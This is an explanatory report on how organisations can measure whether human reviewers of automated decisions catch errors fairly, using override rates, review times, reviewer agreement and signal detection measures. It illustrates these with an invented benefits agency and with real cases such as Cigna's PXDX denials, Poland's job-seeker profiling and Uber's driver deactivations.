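# Monitoring Human Oversight of Automated Decisions: Indicators of Effective and Fair Review, and How to Track Them

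## Human review of automated decisions and the four ways it can turn out

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks what a computer system proposes or decides about someone and has the power to change it. Public bodies and companies use such systems to judge benefit claims, rank job applicants, estimate whether a suspect will reoffend and suspend accounts on online platforms. Some systems use machine learning and others follow fixed rules. The recommendation is the system's proposal in a case before any person has checked it. The reviewer is the person who checks it, and an override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the recommendation.

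Lawmakers now rely heavily on human reviewers as a safeguard. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. As *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) recounts, Green argued that many of these policies assume people can do a job that, on the evidence, they cannot do reliably. An organisation has to measure how well its own reviewers perform to find out whether they do the job.

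### Before the decision or after it

A caseworker at a benefits office may read the recommendation and the claimant's file before any letter goes out, or the letter may go out automatically and a caseworker opens the file only if the claimant objects. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, calls the caseworker's role before an automated decision (ADM is short for automated decision-making) human "involvement" and the role afterwards human "intervention".

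Under UK law, a decision is solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in taking it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, the organisation must explain it, let the person respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Human involvement therefore determines whether these safeguards apply, while human intervention is one of them. The ICO published its interpretation of the rules for consultation in March 2026, in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming that November, so details may change.

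Involvement can protect everyone before any harm occurs. Intervention helps only the people who ask for it, and the ICO allows an organisation up to a month to act on a request, or three if it is complex. A claimant whose payments stopped by mistake may go without them for that whole time, even if the reviewer then spots the mistake at once. The ICO does not count spot checks as intervention, because the affected person does not request them.

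The Dutch data protection authority concluded that Uber's drivers had no adequate review before they lost access to their accounts. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, summarises the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers they flagged for possible fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. The Dutch authority imposed the fine in August 2026 after complaints from 171 French drivers. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reported that the authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

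### Why the presence of a reviewer proves nothing

A missing reviewer is easier to notice than one who barely reviews. The employers the ICO questioned about automated recruitment tools had people involved, and most believed the tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO disagreed. Its *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who sees each candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green score. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those red rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked the button. One recruitment round can therefore contain real review for some candidates and none for others, and in this case the candidates who got none were those the system had marked down.

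The manager's habit is close to what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". If a system is nearly always right, it is reasonable for a busy person to attend to something else. When nothing bad follows for a while, the inattention becomes entrenched, which two researchers in the field named "learned carelessness". A more accurate system may therefore end up with less careful reviewers.

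Expertise does not seem to stop people from trusting automated systems too much. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes a 2023 experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both experienced and inexperienced radiologists. Other people trust the system too little, or themselves too much, and override correct outputs.

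Review can be empty because of working conditions and management pressure rather than the reviewer's psychology. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a system compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had declared, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many passed them on without proper review, under targets that rewarded the number issued.

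Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can reliably reduce a system's risks only under four conditions, which offer a way to classify such failures. First, the person needs causal power, meaning the ability to change something that matters. A stop button that doesn't work provides none, and neither does an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Second, the person needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see that something is wrong and how to fix it. Third, the person needs self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, which exhaustion or boredom can take away. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Finally, the person needs fitting intentions, meaning they must want to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university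 admissions might fully meet the other three conditions and still overrule the system whenever it ranked people of colour highly.

The Polish advisers whose managers forbade overrides lacked causal power. On the EDPS's reading, the Robodebt staff had the power and understanding in theory, but their targets drew their intentions away from protecting claimants. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so an organisation that withholds any of these has appointed someone to take the blame who isn't responsible. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call the result an illusion of control.

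The four conditions are useful as a checklist for designing a reviewer's job, but less useful for judging how the job is going. Each is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. An agency could train its reviewers well and give them time and authority, but it would still need to count the wrong decisions they miss to know how common those are.

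### The four outcomes

A recommendation is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or overrides it, so there are four possible outcomes. A recommendation is right if it matches the reference decision, which is the answer that a careful, independent re-examination of the case would give.

A hypothetical benefits agency makes yes-or-no decisions on claims. In one month, its system produces 10,000 recommendations, of which 1,000 are wrong. Reviewers check all 10,000 and override 500, of which 400 were wrong and 100 were right.

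| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation wrong | 600 (missed errors) | 400 (corrected errors) | 1,000 |
| Recommendation right | 8,900 (correct decisions left alone) | 100 (introduced errors) | 9,000 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

Three rates follow from the table, each with its own denominator:

- The override rate is the share of all reviewed cases in which the reviewer departed from the recommendation: 500 / 10,000 = 5%.
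- The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers overrode: 400 / 1,000 = 40%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers overrode: 100 / 9,000 = 1.1%.

At the end of the month, 700 errors remain, made up of the 600 that reviewers missed and the 100 that they introduced. Without review, the agency would have sent out 1,000. Review therefore reduced the number of errors in the agency's decisions, even though reviewers missed more errors than they caught.

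A false alarm rate of 1.1% matters more than it appears to next to a detection rate of 40%, because it applies to correct recommendations, which outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. Raising the detection rate by one percentage point removes 10 errors a month, while raising the false alarm rate by one point adds 90.

The arithmetic is this simple only because the agency decides yes or no, so overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer. Where the decision is a sum of money, or one of three categories as in Poland, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another, and the table needs another cell for these overrides.

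### What counts as effective, and as fair

Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight by what the reviewer is in a position to do, while Gaube and colleagues define it by how far it makes harms from the system less likely and less severe. This report uses the second definition because it is the one an agency can test against its cases.

The invented agency's review passes on a simple count, because it reduced errors from 1,000 to 700. But the table gives every error the same weight. Wrongly refusing a claim may leave a family unable to pay the rent, whereas wrongly granting one costs the agency some money. Suppose the 400 corrections mostly stopped small payments to people who didn't qualify, and the 100 new errors mostly cut off people in need. Then the review might well have increased the overall harm even though it reduced the number of errors.

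Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of ambition. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is harder because the person has to recognise bad outputs and decide whether to override them. The most demanding is synergy, where the person also leaves good outputs alone, and does both well enough that the person and system together do better than either would alone. The agency's reviewers manage some error detection. The table doesn't show whether they achieve synergy, because it has no figure for how many mistakes the caseworkers would make if they decided the same claims without the system.

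Reviewers are there to protect fairness as well as accuracy. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) lists both inaccurate and unfair outputs among the risks that oversight should reduce, and the EDPS includes promoting fairness in its definition of effective oversight. For measurement, review is fair if errors and their corrections are distributed equally across different groups of people.

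This kind of failure can be invisible in a table of totals. Suppose the 1,000 wrong recommendations were split evenly between two groups of claimants, and 300 of the 400 corrections went to one group and 100 to the other. Reviewers would have caught 60% of the errors in the first group and 20% in the second, missing 200 and 400 errors respectively, but every figure in the agency's table would be the same as before. The gap would come from the reviewers, because the system made the same number of mistakes in each group.

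### Who watches the reviewers

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight addresses patterns across many cases and can lead to changes in the system, the task, the staff or the organisation. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations.

One worked example is a hiring system that transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor audio produces bad transcripts, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and bad transcripts can lower scores. In the real-time layer, the hiring manager checks the audio and transcription quality for each applicant and can disregard the score. In the systemic layer, a technician tracks how scores shift between subgroups and can switch the scoring off. Compliance officers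 judge whether the problems that reach them amount to unfairness. Writing down these roles revealed that it could become unclear which of two formally designated overseers was responsible.

The benefits agency's reviewers belong to the real-time layer, but measuring how well they do is systemic work. This is because a reviewer who wrongly accepts a recommendation doesn't know it at the time, the pattern appears only over many cases, and reviewers don't control the remedies (training, more time per case, a different screen). Reviews that people request after a decision need the same monitoring. The ICO tells organisations to analyse the outcomes of these reviews, since regular reversals may point to a fault in the system itself. Compliance staff also need the figures to judge whether the review meets any legal duties.

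Ordinary records contain little of the table. If the agency's files hold the recommendation and the final decision for each case, a manager can count the 500 overrides and 9,500 acceptances in the bottom row, but can't work out the four cells above it from those totals. Reviewers who picked 5% of cases at random to override would also override 500, but on average only 50 of those recommendations would have been wrong and 450 right, and the month would end with 1,400 errors instead of 700. The files don't distinguish a missed error from a correct recommendation that the reviewer accepted, because the recommendation and the decision agree in both, and they don't distinguish an introduced error from a correction. To tell them apart, the agency has to establish the right answer for at least a sample of cases, or else rely on indicators, which are quantities it can observe, such as review times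 or the results of appeals, that may move with the numbers in those four cells.

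## How often reviewers disagree with the system, and how long they take

Case-handling software usually records when a reviewer opens a file and when they enter a decision. From these logs an organisation can calculate the override rate and three other measures of reviewer activity without working out the right answer in a single case:

- Review time runs from the moment a reviewer opens a case to the moment they enter a decision. The median is safer than the mean, because one file left open over lunch can outweigh hundreds of hasty decisions.
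- The opening rate is the share of decided cases in which the reviewer opened the underlying file first, and didn't rely only on the screen with the recommendation.
- Reviewer agreement is the share of cases in which two reviewers of the same case reach the same decision.

The share of decisions that a person approved is also easy to count, but it is nearly worthless as a measure of oversight, since software can require a click to proceed. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles people play in running AI systems, points out that having to click "approve" on every decision doesn't make someone an overseer.

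### What an override rate can prove

The invented benefits agency's system is wrong in 1,000 of 10,000 cases, and its reviewers override 500 recommendations. Each override can correct at most one error, so they can't have corrected more than 500. In general:

detection rate ≤ override rate ÷ system error rate

The agency's reviewers could have caught at most 5% / 10% = 50% of the errors, and they caught 40%. If they had overridden only 0.5% of cases, the ceiling would have been 5%. At least 950 of the 1,000 errors would then have gone uncorrected, however well the reviewers chose the 50 cases they changed. So if the override rate is near zero and the error rate is known to be well above zero, review must be missing most errors.

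When reviewers override more recommendations than are wrong, they must have changed some correct ones. If 10% of 10,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 15%, they have changed at least 500 correct ones, even if they found every error.

A moderate override rate does not by itself show that review is effective. The table compares the agency's reviewers, who override 5% of cases, with a team that overrides 5% at random and with no review.

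| | Agency's reviewers | Random team | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Corrected errors | 400 | 50 | 0 |
| Missed errors | 600 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Introduced errors | 100 | 450 | 0 |
| Errors at the end of the month | 700 | 1,400 | 1,000 |

The random team leaves 400 more errors than the system would have made alone, although its override rate is the same as that of the agency's reviewers. This is possible because the override rate mixes two quantities:

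override rate = (error rate × detection rate) + (share of correct recommendations × false alarm rate)

For the agency's reviewers this is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1.1%, and for the random team it is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 5%. Both come to 5%. Even someone who knows the error rate has one equation with two unknowns. With 500 overrides, the month could end with between 500 errors (if every override was right) and 1,500 (if every one was wrong). In a yes-or-no decision, review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret, since a falling rate could mean a better system or more passive reviewers.

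### Poland's one in a hundred

Poland's job centres come close to the extreme case. An algorithm there used 24 pieces of information to sort people into three profiles. *Poland*, an article published by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, cites early statistics in which clerks overrode just under 1 result in 100. At that rate, clerks could have corrected nearly all of the algorithm's mistakes if it misclassified 1% of people, but at most a tenth of them if it misclassified 10%.

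The Polish figure isn't proof without a measured error rate, and the available evidence is less direct. The state audit office found the system ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. These findings make an error rate as low as 1% hard to believe, but they don't measure it. A job centre might find even a correct profile useless, because people in the third profile, about 30% of the total, were offered little help in practice.

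The clerks rarely overrode the system, and their own accounts also suggest that agreement with it was not the reason. Using interviews, documents and statistics, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* that clerks were reluctant to override the algorithm although they were critical of it. AlgorithmWatch, like the EDPS, points to pressure from managers and lack of time.

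But the override rate also missed some of the clerks' influence. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe "invisible discretionary practices", in which clerks worked around the system without openly correcting it. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from a Berlin internet research institute, reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to the unemployed person's expectations. They could do this before the system calculated anything. For example, clerks had to fit each person's answer about the main obstacle to returning to work into one of 22 predefined options. A clerk who chose an option with the final profile in mind would have changed the outcome without an override appearing in the statistics.

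These workarounds may help or harm the person concerned, and nobody checks them. An agency can look for them by keeping every version of the data entered in a case and counting how often reviewers edit an answer and rerun the system. If the recommendation changes from "refuse" to "grant" after such an edit, the agency should report the case alongside the overrides, even though the final decision matches the last recommendation.

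### Seconds per case and unopened files

Review time is also one-sided evidence, because it can show that a reviewer didn't read a file but not that they did. If a file takes two minutes to read, a reviewer who decided after five seconds didn't read it, but one who decided after ten minutes may have read it closely or been doing something else.

The best-known example comes from Cigna, a large American health insurer. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on its PXDX system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". An algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. If they didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each,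 or about 100 hours in total.

The staffing figures allow a rough check that doesn't depend on the 1.2 seconds. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Working on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, the director would have had less than ten seconds for each. Any organisation can do the same calculation by dividing the hours its reviewers worked by the number of cases they decided, even if its software doesn't record review times.

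The *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against Cigna repeats the 1.2-second figure, but its source is ProPublica's article, so it doesn't independently confirm the number. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company said it had built the system to speed up payment of routine claims, but it didn't respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

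If former employees are right that the doctors saw no patient records, the opening rate for these denials was zero. That would be more damaging than the speed, because a fast reader might get through a short file quickly, but a doctor who never opens it has only the algorithm's result to go on. Cigna told one patient, himself a physician, that a $350 blood test was not "medically necessary", although the test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. An outside reviewer later read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

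Opening the file didn't guarantee a good decision either. Before the outside review, a second Cigna doctor had considered the same patient's appeal and upheld the denial, saying the records showed no earlier deficiency. A high opening rate therefore means only that reviewers had the evidence in front of them. We also can't infer from one reversed denial how many of the other 300,000 were wrong.

### Two reviewers who agree

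Some organisations require two people to approve a serious decision. Uber cited such a rule when four drivers challenged the closure of their accounts for alleged fraud. Its software flagged suspicious activity, and Uber said a specialised team then investigated. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, two members of the team had to agree to close an account, and in 2021 a district court accepted Uber's explanation as evidence of meaningful human intervention.

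In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber hadn't shown real human intervention in its decisions about three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, reports that Uber hadn't explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* adds that the court found the employees' qualifications and knowledge unclear. The court found human intervention plausible enough in the case of the fourth driver, who had a personal interview before losing their account. Uber said it was disappointed and maintained that people had made the decisions.

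The court found that Uber hadn't shown the involvement of two people to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling. The court didn't find that they had never looked at the cases. It also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account. Uber could have strengthened its case by counting how many flagged drivers the team contacted and how many it cleared. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber in 2026 for a more basic failure, which CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, describes as the "complete absence of human intervention" in certain deactivations.

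Agreement between two reviewers is weak evidence partly because they can agree by chance. If two reviewers each override a random 5% of cases without reading them, they will both accept the recommendation in 90.25% of cases and both override it in 0.25%, so they will agree in 90.5%. Two reviewers who accept every recommendation will agree in 100% of cases. Statisticians often correct for chance with Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If two reviewers who each override 5% of cases agreed in 95% of them, kappa would be (95 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5), or about 0.47, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

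Reviewers also tend to miss the same errors, and kappa doesn't solve this problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out the mathematics for software security, where one party writes code and another checks it. The chance that both fail is the product of their separate failure rates only if their failures are unrelated. Otherwise one has to add the covariance, which measures how far they fail on the same cases. The covariance is usually positive because some cases are hard for everyone.

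Suppose two of the agency's reviewers check the same 1,000 wrong recommendations, and each misses 60%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same 36%, or 360 errors. But suppose 500 of the errors are fairly obvious, and each reviewer misses 20% of them, while the other 500 are so well hidden that both reviewers miss them all. Each reviewer still misses 60% overall. If their misses among the obvious errors are unrelated, both miss 4% of those, or 20 errors, plus the 500 hidden ones. Adding the second reviewer therefore reduces the number of missed errors from 600 to 520, rather than to 360.

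Seeing the system's recommendation can lead two reviewers to make the same mistake. Ghanem notes that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view no longer errs independently of the machine. If both reviewers see the recommendation first, their agreement may show only that they both followed it. An agency that wants to learn from double review should hide the recommendation and the first reviewer's decision from the second reviewer.

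When two reviewers disagree on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree in 12% of cases, their error rates must add up to at least 12%, so their average error rate is at least 6%. A low disagreement rate doesn't guarantee that their error rates are low, because both may be wrong when they agree.

### Splitting the figures by direction

In the ICO's example, a recruitment manager only glances at the candidates the system marks red. Such a manager may still turn down many green candidates, because there are more of them than jobs. The overall override rate then looks healthy, even though the manager has barely considered whether the red candidates deserved rejection. The ICO frequently saw evidence of this pattern and says meaningful involvement must reach every candidate. It also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals in which 37% said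 they automated rejections entirely.

An average over all cases can hide this, so every activity indicator needs a separate figure for each direction of the recommendation. Suppose the benefits agency's system recommended granting 7,000 claims and refusing 3,000, and the logs for the month look like this:

| Recommendation | Cases | Overrides | Override rate | Opening rate | Mean review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
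| Grant | 7,000 | 480 | 6.9% | 95% | 4 min |
| Refuse | 3,000 | 20 | 0.7% | 10% | 20 s |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% | 69.5% | 2 min 54 s |

The overall override rate of 5% in the bottom row is inconclusive, because a reasonably attentive office could produce it. The row above shows that reviewers barely check refusals. If 300 of the 3,000 refusals were wrong, reviewers caught at most 20 of them, or 6.7%, and at least 280 people wrongly lost a benefit. Once the agency counts refusals separately, the argument about near-zero override rates applies to them.

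The split also shows who benefits from the reviewers' effort. In this example, reviewers spend almost all their time looking for people who should get less than the system proposed. Cigna's process was even more lopsided, because doctors signed the denials, while correctly coded claims could, by the company's account, be approved automatically. If a system has more than two possible recommendations, such as red, amber and green scores, each needs its own row.

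### When fast agreement is right

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PXDX, defended it to ProPublica as a cheap way to identify claims Cigna had a right to deny. He said that making doctors review each claim manually would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors. A more general version of his argument is that when a system is accurate and a case is easy, a reviewer who agrees within seconds has made the right decision, and a longer look would waste time better spent on difficult cases.

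Short review times can be reasonable for straightforward cases. Suppose an agency has 6,000 straightforward cases, with 30 wrong recommendations among them, and 4,000 complicated cases, with 970. Spending five minutes on each straightforward case would take 500 hours and catch at most 30 errors. Spending five minutes on each complicated case would take about 333 hours and could catch up to 970. An agency short of staff should let its reviewers move quickly through the straightforward cases, because requiring the same minimum time for every case would make its decisions worse.

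But the argument works only if the agency knows which cases are easy and how often the system gets them wrong. It could estimate difficulty from the length of the file, the number of conflicting documents or the system's own uncertainty. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on using human review to reduce discrimination by AI, recommends logging the model's uncertainty in each case, along with whether and why the reviewer agreed. The agency can then compare reviews of similarly difficult cases. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on straightforward cases and six minutes on complicated ones is probably adjusting to the difficulty, while one who spends 20 seconds on both is probably not reading the complicated files.

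A system may be confident and wrong, so its uncertainty alone can't show whether quick acceptances are justified. *Unequal Uncertainty* warns that if only uncertain predictions go to careful human judgement, the certain ones may get rubber-stamp approval. The agency therefore also needs to estimate the error rate among quickly accepted recommendations by having someone re-examine a random sample with the full file open. Planted cases, whose right answers the agency already knows, can show whether reviewers notice errors at that speed. The speed is easy to defend if the audit finds that 0.5% of the quick acceptances were wrong, but not if it finds 8%.

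What the reviewer is meant to judge also matters. ProPublica notes that Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health programmes, automatically block payment of wrongly coded claims but don't reject claims on medical grounds that way. A reviewer may spot a mismatched code at a glance, but medical necessity depends on the patient. To support his defence, Muney would need an error rate from a random sample of PXDX denials, checked against the patients' records. Neither he nor Cigna offered one in their replies to ProPublica.

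## Whether reviewers catch the system's errors

An agency that has reference decisions for its cases can count the errors its reviewers caught, but the count alone is misleading because it rises when the system makes more errors. The invented benefits agency's reviewers caught 400 of 1,000 wrong recommendations. If a faulty software update doubled the errors to 2,000 and the reviewers still caught 40%, the monthly report would show 800 catches, while the errors they missed would rise from 600 to 1,200. If an update instead halved the errors, equally careful reviewers would catch only 200 and might look lazy.

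In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants received advice from an AI system that the researchers deliberately made less accurate over time. It was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Participants could catch at most one error in the first ten cases and caught 5.8 on average in the last ten, but the share of heart sounds they classified correctly fell from 81% to 58%.

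The detection rate avoids this problem because it divides the number of errors reviewers caught by the number they could have caught. But a reviewer who overrides every decision has a detection rate of 100%, so the rate means little without the false alarm rate.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory combines the two rates. Psychologists developed it to study how people decide whether they heard a faint tone. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring an AI system as the same kind of task, in which the reviewer has to detect a wrong recommendation.

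The theory assumes that a reviewer who reads a case forms an impression of how strongly the evidence speaks against the recommendation. Wrong recommendations usually produce stronger evidence than correct ones, but the two overlap, since some correct recommendations look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. In the simplest version, the evidence follows one bell curve for correct recommendations and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. The reviewer overrides when the evidence passes a threshold. Two numbers then describe the reviewer:

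- Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell wrong recommendations from correct ones.
- The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the curves. A reviewer with a high c overrides only on strong evidence, and one with a negative c overrides readily.

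The formulas are:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. The spreadsheet function for z is usually NORM.S.INV.

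For the agency's reviewers, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(1.1%) is −2.29, which gives a d′ of 2.03 and a c of 1.27. The team that overrides at random has detection and false alarm rates of both 5%, so its d′ is 0 and its c is 1.64. Of the two teams, only the agency's reviewers can tell which cases deserve an override. The table adds three variations on the agency's reviewers.

| | d′ | c | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Errors left |
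|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random team | 0 | 1.64 | 5% | 5% | 1,400 |
| Agency's reviewers | 2.03 | 1.27 | 40% | 1.1% | 700 |
| Same sensitivity, neutral criterion | 2.03 | 0 | 85% | 15% | about 1,550 |
| Same sensitivity, best criterion | 2.03 | 1.08 | 47% | 1.8% | about 690 |
| Higher sensitivity, same criterion | 3.00 | 1.27 | 59% | 0.3% | about 430 |

A criterion as strict as 1.27 is reasonable because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. With a neutral criterion, reviewers would catch 85% of the system's errors but override so many correct recommendations that the total number of errors would be higher than without review. Even the best criterion would prevent only about 13 errors a month, so an agency that wants fewer errors should work on sensitivity, the reviewers' ability to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones.

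That conclusion changes if missing an error does more or less harm than introducing one. The best criterion is ln(R) / d′, where ln is the natural logarithm and R is the number of correct recommendations times the harm from an introduced error, divided by the number of wrong recommendations times the harm from a missed error. If both do equal harm, R is 9. If a missed error does five times as much harm, R is 1.8 and the best criterion drops to about 0.3. Reviewers would then catch 77% of the errors and wrongly change nearly 10% of the correct recommendations, which the agency should accept.

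### Choosing the remedy

Suppose two offices each check 10,000 recommendations, 1,000 of them wrong, and each catches 100 of the errors. One office is cautious and also changes 4 correct recommendations, while the other is confused and changes 450. The cautious office has a d′ of 2.0 and a c of 2.3. Its staff can recognise errors but act only on the most blatant. Poland's job centres may have been like this, since the clerks were critical of the algorithm but under pressure not to override it. More training would do little for such an office. Its reviewers need the authority to override, time to write up their reasons, and targets they can meet even when they disagree with the system.

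The confused office has a d′ of 0.4. If its managers only encouraged overrides, they would get more mistaken overrides. These reviewers need better information about each case or training in how to read it. Gaube and colleagues list poorly designed interfaces and too little time to view the evidence among the things that prevent people from noticing problems.

In *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (2026), Jakob, Shechter and colleagues draw the same distinction for people who look for discrimination. Training suits people who can't recognise the evidence. For people who recognise it but set the wrong threshold, they suggest measures such as correcting beliefs about how common discrimination is. A benefits agency could similarly tell reviewers how often its system is wrong.

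When reviewers leave files unread, an agency can misjudge why they miss errors. In the agency's monthly logs, reviewers opened only 10% of the 3,000 refusal files and overrode 20 refusals. Suppose 300 of the refusals were wrong and 18 of the 20 overrides were right. Across all refusals, d′, which measures how well reviewers distinguish wrong decisions from right ones, is 1.6, and c, which measures their reluctance to override, is 2.4. The remaining overrides give 2.3 and 1.0 for grants, which makes reviewers seem very reluctant to overturn a refusal. However, if they opened refusal files at random and overrode nothing unread, they caught 18 of the 30 errors they had a chance to see. For those opened files, d′ is 2.7 and c is 1.1, so reviewers judge refusals well when they read them. An agency should therefore check the opening rate before it pays for training or rewrites its override policy.

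### Wrong scores on real calls

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to test whether working professionals notice errors. Staff at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that the fault fed incorrect values, often zeros, into the calculation, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. Most of the discrepancies were small. The researchers recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 reports.

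The tool labelled a report a mandatory investigation if the score for the risk that the child would be removed from home reached 18. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to override the label and drop the report without investigating it. They overrode 34% of these labels overall, and 43% of those that were due only to the fault.

The difference is in the right direction but small. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't give a separate override rate for correct labels, but workers must have overridden fewer than 34% of them. Even if half the labels had been wrong, the override rate for correct ones would be 25% and d′ would be only 0.5. If few were wrong, d′ would be closer to 0.24.

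Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. If a decision to investigate counts as flagging an error, d′ is about 0.8. The later home visits support the workers' judgement. Social workers took on more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited in this score range.

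De-Arteaga and colleagues offer some likely reasons. The workers had the details of the call, could look up the correct records in the county's database, and had learned the job without a score. Having to get a supervisor's approval may also have discouraged them from dropping reports. Nobody varied these conditions deliberately, so the study can't separate their effects.

The results don't establish that workers knew a score was wrong. A worker who ignored the tool and relied on the records would also depart from faulty scores more often than from sound ones. Workers did pay some attention to the tool, since the share of reports qualifying for the mandatory label that were investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. But they had other legitimate reasons to override it, such as a recent investigation of the family. "Wrong" here means only that the score differed from the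 tool's intended output, and a correctly calculated score can still misjudge a family.

### Effects of the screen and the label

A change to the review screen can alter the kinds of mistakes people make without altering how many. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group had no AI help. Three groups saw a recommendation from a system that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

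Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. In the three groups that saw a recommendation, it was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than among people without AI, so these groups accepted a theme on weaker evidence. The group that explored without a recommendation had roughly the same criterion as people without AI, but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. People with more relevant knowledge had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different.

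If forensic examiners lowered their criterion in this way, they would make more false matches and miss fewer true ones. But Benk and Miller measured how ready people were to say that a theme was present, not how ready they were to overrule the AI, and each person solved only 20 puzzles. Their experiment is a good reason to compare both kinds of error when testing a new screen, but it doesn't show which screen leads to the best reviewing.

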